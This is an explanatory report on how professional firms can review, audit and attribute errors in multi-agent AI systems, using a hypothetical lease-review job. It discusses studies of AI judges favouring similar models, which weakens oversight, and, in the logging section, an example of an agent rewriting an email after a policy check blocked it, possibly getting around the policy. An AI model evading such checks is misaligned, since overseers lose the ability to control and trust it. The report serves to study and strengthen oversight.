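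Models that mark other models' work have a similar bias, giving higher marks to models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge answers from 39 models to hard exam questions, without an answer key. They measured the similarity between each judge and each model it marked by how much more their answers overlapped than their accuracy would predict. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this reflected real differences in accuracy, but when the researchers held accuracy constant, the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were statistically significant for every judge. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent, although the Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version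 and the Llama model 51.

These judges worked from memory. A critic that can open the lease can look up the rent, so the study probably overstates the problem for critics with access to the files. The findings apply more directly to a critic that has only a draft and its own knowledge of the law. The problem may also be growing. On their project page, Goel and colleagues report that across more than 100 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, mistakes have become more similar as the models have become more capable.

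*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the single model, because a firm can't be sure in advance which model will do best on its own questions. On 98.4 per cent of questions at least one model was right, so on about 14 per cent the vote missed a correct answer that a model had given. A firm that runs several models might therefore learn more by sending their disagreements to a person than by counting votes.

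Letting agents discuss their answers doesn't reliably protect a correct minority view. In another of the forecasting cases in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, criticism from other agents suppressed one. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reach almost total consensus and correct hardly any errors, while small models stay more independent.

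If that pattern holds in professional work, two reviewers who are better individually could miss more errors as a pair than two weaker ones. Two reviewers that each miss 10 per cent of errors, with a correlation of 0.8 between their misses, would both miss 8.2 per cent of errors. Two that each miss 20 per cent, with a correlation of 0.2, would both miss 7.2 per cent. Nobody has published these correlations for the critics that audit and law firms use, so a firm would need to measure them by running its critics on documents with known errors.

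### What failed teams have in common

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and their colleagues (2025) set out a taxonomy that much of the later research on agent teams builds on. They collected 1,642 traces (records of what each agent received, produced and did) from seven frameworks for building agent teams, and sorted the failures into 14 types. People who applied the categories agreed closely, with a kappa score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then labelled the full set, so the failure counts depend partly on one model's judgment of others.

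The 14 types fall into three groups. Some come from the system's design, as when an agent disobeys the task specification. Others arise between agents, as when one ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification. The rest are failures of verification. The verifiers in these teams often made superficial checks, such as confirming that a program compiled without testing whether it did what the user wanted. Adding a check against the original goal raised one team's success rate by 15.6 percentage points. The critic in the lease team makes similarly superficial checks.

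The teams ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the frequencies are out of date, but papers from 2026 still use the categories to classify the failures they report.

The remedy may not work as well in the professions. The improved team wrote software, and a test can quickly show whether a program works. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes software as something of an exception for this reason. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the output.

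### How far an error spreads

In a 2026 study, Xie and colleagues planted one false claim in teams of agents and recorded which agents adopted it. An agent counted as adopting the claim if its output repeated or relied on it without rejecting it. When all messages passed through a central agent, every agent adopted the claim. In a layered chain, 92 per cent did, and when every agent could talk to every other, 98 per cent did. Agents seldom dropped the claim once they had adopted it, with an estimated recovery rate of between zero and 2.5 per cent per round.

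Their model shows why repetition is dangerous. If one colleague who holds the claim persuades an agent with probability β, then *k* such colleagues persuade it with probability 1 − (1 − β)^*k*. The estimated β was 0.37 for the team in which everyone talks to everyone, so one colleague persuades an agent 37 per cent of the time and four colleagues persuade it 84 per cent of the time, even if all four got the claim from the same place. The formula treats the four as independent attempts, a mistake that a careful reader would try to avoid.

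The researchers also derive an early warning of runaway spread, based on how strongly a network feeds messages back into itself. This measure is zero in a strictly one-way chain like the lease team's, so the team would get no warning, even though the error would still reach the end.

The experiment shows what happens once a false claim is circulating, but not how often false claims arise. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) tracked false statements that the models produced themselves and found that they became less common along the chain. In chains of three agents, a score for invented content fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later agents seem to have removed many invented claims but also damaged some true content.

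One explanation for the difference is that a model's inventions often look odd to the next agent, while a plausible claim gives it no reason to object. Xie and colleagues observe that teams filter out independent, one-off deviations, and that problems arise when agents keep reusing the same context. The £120,000 rent in Lease 212 is plausible because it looks like any other rent and appears in a signed lease.

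### When a team does better than one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. The tools, prompts and computing budget stayed the same so that a team could not do better simply by doing more work.

The effect of using a team depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a team under an orchestrator raised the success rate from a single agent's 34.9 per cent to 63.1 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before, the same kind of team lowered the success rate from 56.8 to 28.2 per cent. Across all tasks and team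 structures, teams lowered performance by an average of 0.3 per cent.

Reading 400 leases is more like the financial task, because an agent can read one lease without knowing what is in the others. Some of the later work is more like the planning task. If one guarantee covers thirty shops, for example, somebody has to consider those leases together.

The researchers also counted kinds of error. The table gives their rates in per cent, with a dash where they report no figure.

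| Kind of error | Single agent | Separate agents, no checking | Agents that debate | Orchestrator | Orchestrator plus direct messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7 | 16.8 | 11.5 | 9.1 | – |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1 | 23.2 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 26.4 |
| Omitting earlier context | 15.8–25.2 | 24.1 | 11.2 | 8.3 | – |
| Failed coordination | – | 0 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.4 |

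The orchestrator did most to prevent omissions, which are among the hardest errors to notice in the final document. But omissions here include only information that had already come up in the job, and an orchestrator can't restore a fact that none of its agents has found. Lease 212 would count as an omission if one agent had seen the amendment and a later one had ignored it.

The study also reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for separate agents and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. These figures measure the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. They can't be ratios of failed tasks, because a single agent failed 53.4 per cent of the time, so no team could fail more than 1.9 times as often. The actual ratio was between about 1.1 and 1.3. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the 17.2 and 4.4 figures beside its theorem about failure rates, where they could easily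 be mistaken for such ratios.

Teams whose structure included some verification made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4 per cent fewer in financial analysis. Separate agents with no cross-checking made 4.6 per cent more errors than a single agent. Teams with an orchestrator completed about the same share of tasks as single agents (46.3 per cent compared with 46.6 per cent), but took nearly four times as many turns. Fewer errors may still justify the extra turns for a firm that signs its work, because staff will notice an unfinished task but may not notice a false figure.

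Kim, Gu and colleagues found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could already do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This was their most robust finding, and it suggests that a firm should retest its team against a single agent whenever it changes models. On a web research task, teams that mixed strong and weak models under an orchestrator scored 12.6 points below teams made up only of the strong model. Using a different model as critic, as the FRC suggests, can therefore make results worse if that model is weaker. Strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator, so the lease firm should probably use its best model for the extractor.

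The FRC gives further reasons to divide work. A model has a limited amount of computation for each response, and it may miss some instructions in a prompt that contains many. Smaller tasks also allow review between steps. In the FRC's example, a hypothetical audit firm builds a tool that picks out contracts with a higher risk of misstated revenue. The tool extracts relevant passages in one step and evaluates them in another, and it cites the source of each passage. Ordinary code adds up the risk scores. The firm prompts the model to ask a person when it is unsure. This design would catch many errors but, like EY's, it would have missed lease 212, because the original lease is clear.

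*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes going further, by splitting work into small steps and relying on redundancy and consensus. If five attempts at a step are independent and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a majority will be wrong only about 0.12 per cent of the time. But if five extractors all open the original of lease 212, their errors are not independent, and they will all return the same wrong figure of £120,000.

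A second opinion on that lease is useful only if it starts from different evidence. The retailer's bank statements show that it pays the shop's landlord £150,000 a year. An agent that worked from these payments, without seeing the extractor's table, would report a different rent, and even a critic running on the same model as the extractor could notice the discrepancy.

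## What a human can check before signing

The signing professional can provide that kind of second opinion herself by opening the folder, phoning the landlord or remembering what the retailer paid last year. Whether she catches the error in lease 212 depends on what she checks and how early.

### Reviewing the memo and overseeing the work

The FRC expects a reviewer of a finished output to ask whether it is complete, accurate and consistent with what she already knows about the company. She may also need to form her own view to compare it with, for example by reading the documents behind a summary. If she oversees the work at control points, she can step in before the output is finished.

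Suppose the lease job has a control point just after the system sorts the files, and the screen shows 412 documents for 400 leases. The professional asks what the other twelve are and finds the amendment to lease 212 within minutes. The finished memo contains neither number, so reading it would not prompt the professional to ask about the extra documents.

Control points can miss things too. Someone who approves the file list, then the table, then the sums may never ask whether the memo answers the client's question. For the lease job, the two kinds of check compare like this:

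| Error | Reading the finished memo | Looking at a control point |
|---|---|---|
| The memo cites a court case that doesn't exist | Visible if she looks the case up | Visible if she checks the research notes |
| The extractor never opened an amendment | Invisible | Visible in a list of the files it opened |
| The orchestrator left "as amended" out of the task | Invisible unless the memo states its scope | Visible in the extractor's instructions |
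| The writer dropped the conditions on a right to leave | Visible only beside the lease | Visible beside the extractor's table |
| No agent considered a guarantee that covers thirty shops | Visible to a reader who knows the business | Easy to miss, since every step looks complete |

*From Review to Reuse* (2026) tested whether seeing an agent's steps helps people check its work. Twenty people who use AI agents every week judged whether an agent had completed an office task correctly, such as screening CVs or sorting news articles. They were right in 7 of 23 sessions when they had only the chat and the final output, and in 15 of 23 when they could also open a diagram of the agent's steps, with the inputs and outputs of each. The diagram helped most when the agent had sent articles to the wrong destination, because the error was plainly visible in the diagram's branches. It helped less when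 the agent had accepted a fictional address as European, because the steps looked sound and only the agent's judgment was wrong.

People who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them assumed the task had worked because there were three CVs and three entries in the final sheet. People who compared sources, such as the instructions and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. But participants chose their own methods, so those who compared sources may have done better because they were more careful people. Every task contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have had a perfect score. The results therefore don't show how often extra checking leads people to reject good work.

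Three small studies at Microsoft, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), give less reason for optimism. In each, twelve people checked the work of an agent that browses the web. People made the fewest mistakes when the agent's work was summarised as a flowchart, one of three formats tested. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A redesigned display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When people using this display missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

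The two results may differ because the helpful diagram let people open each step and see the data, whereas the flowchart emphasised the overall process. A list of the files the extractor opened would therefore be more useful to the professional who signs than a box labelled "review lease file".

### Errors that a reviewer can look up

In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026), who works for a New York appeals court, separates errors of commission from errors of omission. An error of commission, such as an invented case or a misquoted source, appears on the page, so the reviewer can check it against the record. An error of omission, such as a missing precedent or material fact, leaves nothing on the page to check. Williams argues that the only way to find it is to redo the work, so reviewing the output can't be enough "even in principle". This goes a little too far, because a specialist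 may notice that a leading case is missing, and a count of files can expose a gap without anyone rereading 400 leases. But both checks depend on knowledge from outside the memo.

False citations get the most attention because they are the easiest errors to prove. A director at the contract software company Avvoka, quoted in the Law Gazette (2026), said that "a cited rule either exists or it doesn't". Citing a real case for something it does not say is harder to spot. In an English small claims matter in April 2026, two solicitors put their names to documents that cited real cases with wrong references, for propositions the cases did not support. Opposing counsel found the mistakes, according to Legal Futures' *Why law firms are getting AI supervision wrong* (2026). A public defender in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same problem with commercial research tools,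 whose answers sounded reasonable until one read the case.

Software can do some of this checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs containing planted citation errors. GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, found 84.4 per cent of the errors when it could search in several steps. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55.0 per cent. This implies that about three in five of its warnings were false alarms, and a person would have to clear each one. All five models struggled with subtler errors.

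A clean citation check can also make a reviewer overconfident. Rafael Patron, who chairs a technical committee of Italian AI professionals, points out in Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026) that an analysis may cite only genuine cases and still rest on a misreading of the facts or omit the point that would have changed the advice. A junior's research note usually shows where its author was unsure, through a hedged sentence or a thin paragraph. An AI-drafted note tends to read as finished throughout, so the supervisor has one less clue about where to look.

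Omissions may be more common than invented content. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on clinical summaries written by language models, which found omissions in 3.45 per cent of cases and invented content in 1.47 per cent. The rates for leases could be quite different. The paper adds that a summary can contain only true statements and still reverse the meaning of its source by leaving things out.

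### How many planted errors people find

The most detailed recent experiment on hidden errors, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), gave 36 programmers six short tasks each and an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed a visible test, and in two it passed the visible tests but broke a requirement in the brief. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

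Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the tasks where they missed it, so a firm will learn very little by asking reviewers whether they feel confident. The time they took was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to fixing the defect, so the gap overstates the value of reading slowly.

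Participants caught more hidden defects after a warning, but the effect may have been brief. They caught the defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Participants also saw their results halfway through, and their catch rate rose from 28 per cent in the first half to 51 per cent in the second. Practice may explain part of that rise.

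In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to check debt collection files, which averaged about 55 pages, against seven legal requirements. Some students worked alone, while the others saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, with quotations linked to the relevant page. The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26 per cent faster than those who worked alone.

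Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. When unaided students rejected a file because of the balance owed, they were right 30 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for assisted students. Assistance did not help students find faults in the chain of ownership of a debt, where both groups caught half of the six. Assisted students noticed most of the AI's mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a question that unaided students got right.

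In the same results, the AI and the student together were one to three percentage points more accurate than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but the study did not show that this advantage was statistically significant. The student still matters legally, since somebody has to decide. But the study gives a court little reason to expect that keeping the student would make decisions much more accurate than the AI's alone.

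Time pressure probably makes reviewers miss more defects. The students had ten minutes per file, while lawyers at the Los Angeles court that supplied the files have about four. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Unaided students rejected files with such defects in 8 of 11 reviews. They also had a checklist, which the court's standard procedure does not include, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the extra time.

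Explanations that argue for an answer can mislead the person checking it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and judgments of a model that was wrong were significantly less accurate than raters with no help. Raters who saw only the model's overall verdict, or evidence without any judgments, were not significantly less accurate. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with lay people. When both saw a wrong AI label with no explanation, the tutors went wrong 66 per cent of the time and the lay people 76 per cent. When the AI also gave its reasoning in text, the two groups did not differ significantly. The linked quotations in the law students' experiment were instead meant to send the reader to the quoted page.

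Two experiments with auditors concern data analysis tools rather than agents, but they are relevant to anyone who signs work from a system somebody else built. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that auditors followed up fewer red flags from tests they had not helped to develop. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes the other experiment, in which auditors' judgments shifted with how sophisticated they believed a tool to be. This effect disappeared when a supervisor said that auditors had not been sensitive enough to signs of misstatement. A partner who says this at the start of a job may therefore do some good with little effort.

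Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes this "prevalence effect", in which people who seldom see a positive case get used to answering "negative". Adding reviewers may not help, because people who see the same run of negative cases tend to make the same mistakes. So the share of errors that reviewers catch could fall as agents make fewer of them.

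One remedy is to form a view before seeing the agent's. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people who saw a model's top answers did better on questions the model had got right, but not meaningfully better on those it had got wrong. It did not find this pattern when people answered parts of the question without seeing the model's answer. The professional could do something similar by reading ten leases and writing down the rents before she opens the extractor's table. Another remedy is to list the assumptions in an AI's plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that people given prompts about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people given "what if" questions accepted the most.

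### What a clean sample proves

Few professionals will read all 400 leases. Suppose she picks 60 of the extractor's lease summaries at random, compares each with the file and finds no error. If a share *p* of all the summaries is wrong, the chance that 60 random picks are all correct is about (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The largest error rate that she can't rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

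(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 4.9 per cent.

The "rule of three" gives almost the same answer without a calculator. After *n* clean checks, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. After 60 clean checks, then, up to 5 per cent of the 400 summaries, or 20, may still be wrong at 95 per cent confidence. An exact calculation that accounts for there being only 400 summaries gives 18.

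If more than 18 of the summaries were wrong, a sample of this size would have exposed at least one of them more than 95 per cent of the time. A clean sample isn't evidence that 18 are wrong. To be equally confident that fewer than four are wrong, she would have to check 211 summaries. To rule out even a single error, she would have to check all 380.

The calculation also assumes that she recognises every error in the summaries she opens. If she spots only two in five, roughly the programmers' rate, the limit rises to about 12 per cent, or 48 leases. She could miss the error in lease 212 even if it were in her sample, because the summary agrees with the original lease and she might not think to look for an amendment.

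Random sampling is weakest when errors cluster in a few unusual documents. Suppose five of the shops are in Scotland and the extractor misreads only their leases. A random sample of 60 will include none of them 44 per cent of the time. The limit of 18 still holds, but it covers only the number of misread leases, and one of the five could be for the retailer's largest shop. She would do better to check every Scottish lease, every lease with an amendment and the ten highest rents, and then take a random sample of the rest.

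Checking a sample of the summaries cannot reveal a lease that has no summary. To find one, the person signing has to start from another record, such as the list of shops or the rent payments in the bank statements, and look for the matching summary. Auditors call this testing for completeness.

Many systems flag uncertain items for review, but checking only those items can miss errors that ordinary checks would catch. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated both approaches for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Even when the AI flagged every error that the researchers assumed it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, compared with 27 when reviewers also made ordinary checks of unflagged cases. In the combined approach, mishandled flags did more harm than errors the AI failed to flag, because flagged cases got no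 further check.

### Does checking cancel the saving?

Reading all 400 leases would use up most of what the firm saves by using agents. Williams describes this problem as the "verification-value paradox". Saving time with a tool creates more reason to verify its work by hand, which often leaves little net benefit. This objection holds for omissions, because checking for them fully means doing the job again.

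The objection that checking uses up the time saved is weaker for facts that a citation can locate. The law students saved 26 per cent of their time, even counting the time they spent checking. Firms hope for much larger savings from agents, but the students' work was also more accurate. The comparison should also be with how people actually work, and in the Los Angeles court they spent four minutes on each file and missed many defects.

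The usual answer is to base the amount of review on the consequences of an error and the tested reliability of the system. Patron, in Legal Futures, thinks supervision will become unworkable if it re-examines everything. He would give a covering letter an ordinary reading against the file and reserve close testing for work such as a note that decides whether a client brings a claim. The FRC treats two hypothetical audit tools differently. One summarises board minutes, and the auditor still has to read the minutes. The other picks out risky revenue contracts. The firm relies on extensive testing beforehand instead of rechecking the tool's choice contract by contract, and its auditors examine the selected contracts themselves.

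This reply is reasonable only if the firm has the evidence to support it. Williams writes that the firm would need to know how often the tool fails at the task, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them in time. He writes that existing studies of legal tools measure particular tools' failure rates at one point in time, but do not measure how serious the failures are or how likely someone is to catch them. Results for one kind of document also do not carry over to another. A tool that reads clean text well may do badly on a 500-page scan, and the amendment to lease 212 was a scan.

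By the rule of three, a pilot of 60 correct leases supports a claim that the error rate is below 5 per cent. To support a claim that it is below one in a thousand, the firm needs about 3,000 correct leases in a row, of the same kinds as the client's. When the vendor changes the model, the firm has to repeat at least some of this testing.

Two systems with almost the same average accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. The system that needed less review probably gave better signals about which of its answers were doubtful. A firm that chose between them by accuracy alone could have to check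 about a third more work.

The firm also has to measure its reviewers to know how much protection their review provides. A high share of drafts accepted at first review may mean the tool is reliable, but Williams notes that it may equally mean the reviewer is lenient. A firm could tell the difference by planting fifty known errors in real jobs, including a few missing amendments, counting how many its reviewers find, and then removing the rest.

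### How reviewers learn to spot errors

People have mostly learned to check leases by reading leases. If agents take over the reading, future partners may have to review work they have never done. Dissanayake and colleagues trace this worry back to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the observation that automating routine work makes people supervisors while depriving them of the experience they need to step in.

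In one study, advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the results suggest that a firm can't replace knowledge of the work with training in using AI agents.

There is little direct evidence from the professions. Seethamraju and Hecimovic studied how audit firms deal with deskilling and automation bias, and found them prepared to manage the risks by controlling how the tools are deployed and giving early-career auditors extra training. The research was qualitative, so it shows what firms intend but doesn't measure how well their trainees can check work. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments to test their prediction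 that automation lowers auditors' motivation and, with it, the quality of their judgment on a later task.

Audit firms could collect better data themselves while some of their trainees still test expenses and contracts by hand. They could give the same files, with planted errors, to those trainees and to others who have only reviewed agents' work.

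## Finding which agent made the error

When an error gets past every reviewer and the client complains, the firm has to identify the agent and the step responsible. This is called failure attribution. For lease 212, an investigator would start with the wrong figure, £960,000, and whatever records the firm had kept.

### What a trace has to hold

Suppose the firm kept only each agent's output. The log shows that the extractor reported a rent of £120,000, the calculator multiplied it by eight, the writer put the result in the memo, and the critic replied "all rents checked, no discrepancies". An investigator would probably conclude that the extractor misread the lease and the critic didn't reread it.

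At least three events could have left this log. The extractor may have received both files and ignored the amendment. The software that turns scans into text may have returned a blank page, leaving the extractor nothing to read. Or the orchestrator may have sent the extractor a list with only one file per lease. Buying a better model for the extractor might therefore not fix the problem. The investigator would also be wrong about the critic, which couldn't have reread the lease because it had only the memo and the table.

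Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that output-only logs show the order of events but not what information each agent had when it acted. They examined 184 failures from Who&When, a benchmark used in much of the research on failure attribution. Its logs leave out the agents' inputs. The researchers found that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of these failures from the outputs alone.

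Investigators therefore need a trace that includes inputs. The table lists most of the fields that Chen and colleagues record, plus the model version and human approvals, which matter for signed work.

| Record | What it could settle about lease 212 |
|---|---|
| Each agent's full input, including instructions and earlier messages | Whether the orchestrator asked for amendments |
| Each agent's output | Which rent the extractor reported |
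| Every tool call, with its arguments, result and status | Which files the extractor opened, and whether the scan produced any text |
| The configuration: agents, prompts, tools and the code that connects them | Whether the critic could open the leases |
| The exact model version and settings | Whether the vendor changed the model after the firm tested it |
| Each human approval, with what the person saw | Whether the professional saw that there were 412 documents for 400 leases |

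A firm can collect most of this without rebuilding its agents. Chen and colleagues copied every request and response using a small program placed between the agents and the language model.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent logs often leave out approvals, retries and handoffs. In the paper's example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. A log that holds only the final email can't show whether the agent followed the policy or found a way around it. Similarly, the entry "file list approved, 14:32" doesn't show whether the professional's screen displayed the number of documents.

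Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a fact the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether the system complied, however many other events it contains. For example, a firm might require a person to approve the file list before any calculation starts. If the log doesn't record the time of the approval, it can't show whether anyone followed that rule.

Outsiders also need a reason to trust the record, because the firm that keeps it may be the one accused. Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection against tampering from zero to three. At level zero, anyone with access can edit the log unnoticed. Level one allows only additions. At level two, each entry is cryptographically linked to the one before, so a later change breaks the chain. Level three adds digital signatures that a third party can verify. Signing an old log after a complaint protects it only from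 that date, since someone may already have altered it. Delay is a weak excuse for poor protection, since a tool from the same research group that checks each tool call and writes a signed record added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds.

### How often software finds the right step

Reading a long trace by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the search. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three systems: one that assembles a new team for each task, one with an orchestrator and a fixed team, and a single agent that repairs software. Three people experienced in debugging such systems labelled the responsible component and the decisive step in each run. Chen and colleagues then tested whether a language model could identify both from the traces.

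With full traces, the model named the right component 65.9 per cent of the time and the right step 30.3 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell as the researchers removed information. The rounded figures, in per cent, were:

| What the model could see | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace | 66 | 30 |
| No configuration or other metadata | 57 | 23 |
| No agent inputs | 56 | 19 |
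| Neither | 54 | 17 |

With better records, the model found the faulty step nearly twice as often, but it still picked the wrong step in about seven runs out of ten. An investigator could use the model's answer to decide where to look first. A firm that relied on that answer alone to tell its client "the extractor failed at step 14" would probably be wrong about the step.

The researchers also gave the model the correct answer to the original task or the results of software tests, which an investigator may not have. Without that help, it found the right component in 59.1 per cent of runs and the right step in 26.1 per cent. The higher figures are a better guide for a complaint about lease 212, because the complaint would supply the correct rent. The lower ones are closer to what a routine internal check would achieve, when nobody yet knows that anything is wrong.

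In the system with an orchestrator and a fixed team, early mistakes were the hardest to find. When the decisive step was in the first third of a run, the model located it 8 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent when it was in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning mistake may show no symptoms until later work fails, though the early mistake on Lease 212 never showed any.

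The human labels are uncertain too. Before the annotators discussed doubtful cases, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is again perfect agreement), was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. Researchers who use this measure often want at least 0.8 and treat about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The annotators later discussed the cases until they all agreed, but two experts in a dispute don't have to agree.

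### When a checker misses the error

Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of a decisive step. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) follow Who&When in defining it as a step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Several steps can meet this definition. For lease 212, either a better extraction or a critic that compared the table with the files would have kept the error out of the memo. By convention, the earliest such step is labeled decisive in the benchmark.

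TraceElephant uses a different rule. If a later agent was supposed to catch an error and missed it, the annotators blame that agent, because the system could still have recovered until then. Suppose the critic was told to check every rent against the lease files and didn't. The critic would be at fault under TraceElephant's rule, but the extractor would be at fault under Who&When's convention. If the critic was told only to compare the memo with the table, it did its job and the blame stays with the extractor. To apply TraceElephant's rule, annotators therefore need the critic's instructions, which an output-only log omits.

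The law of negligence differs from TraceElephant's rule in two ways when the reviewer is human. First, a court can hold more than one person liable to the client. A reviewer's careless check does not usually excuse the person who made the mistake, so both may be liable, and courts in many countries can divide the loss between them. Second, a reviewer who took reasonable care is not negligent, even if they missed a mistake. TraceElephant's rule has no such standard, so a critic that catches 99 errors in 100 would be blamed under it for the one it missed.

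Applying the rule to people would also put the blame for nearly every error on the signing professional, because she is the last person who can stop the memo. Engineers can reasonably use the rule to decide which check to strengthen, but it would be a poor way to decide whom to discipline.

### Newer models and methods

TraceElephant's main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so its scores understate what current models can do. In *CatchBench* (2026), newer models still missed the decisive step in about half of failed runs. GPT-5.5 named it in 45.2 per cent, and repeated runs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2 and 50.0 per cent. These models might do better with full traces, because the test cut each step to 1,500 characters, less than a page of a lease.

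Better search methods also help. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) narrows a trace to a few candidate steps before a model judges them. Its best combination found the right agent in 72.3 per cent of cases and the right step in 50.0 per cent. *FALAT* (2026), which follows the dependencies between steps, reached 73.0 per cent for agents but only 29.1 per cent for steps on the harder, hand-built systems in its tests.

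That gap between agent and step accuracy appears throughout this research. A team may have only four or five agents but dozens of steps, so a lucky guess is much more likely to name the right agent than the right step. On one part of Who&When, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 per cent of cases and the right step in 6.9 per cent. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) concludes that a model "often blames the right agent for the wrong reason". *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the position of the labelled step can distort step scores, so it reports how far a method beats a guess based on position alone.

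*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies the type of error before the agent. The method takes a list of possible failures, such as "an agent deviated from the task requirements", and asks a model whether the whole trace supports, contradicts or fails to settle each one. The model then names an agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this raised the F1 score for naming faulty agents from 41.3 to 53.6 on one benchmark. The score for getting both the agent and its error right barely changed, from 7.0 to 7.5, and specially trained models reached only about 12. A court or regulator would want to know both which agent failed and what it did wrong, and these tools are still poor at identifying the two together.

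The agents themselves can also help find the error. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), each agent reviews its own log, writes a report and votes privately on which component caused the failure. This method was more accurate than a single outside model in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. In a trading system with twelve agents, it identified the fault in 85.3 per cent of runs, compared with 53.9 per cent for the outside model. Where the researchers measured total text processing, the method used 5 to 23 times as much.

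When the agents read each other's reports before voting, accuracy in that trading system fell by 49 percentage points. Many reports mentioned a harmless oddity in one data feed, and the agents converged on blaming the analyst that used it. Human investigators interview witnesses separately for a similar reason.

Two details make the results less impressive for professional work. The researchers gave the voting method the number of faulty components, which an investigator wouldn't have at the start, whereas the outside model could name any number or none. When they planted several faults at once in a medical system, the full version of the method, which includes discussion, found the exact set in at most 29 per cent of runs. Lease 212 could easily involve several faults, including a badly organised folder, an incomplete extraction and a check that was too narrow.

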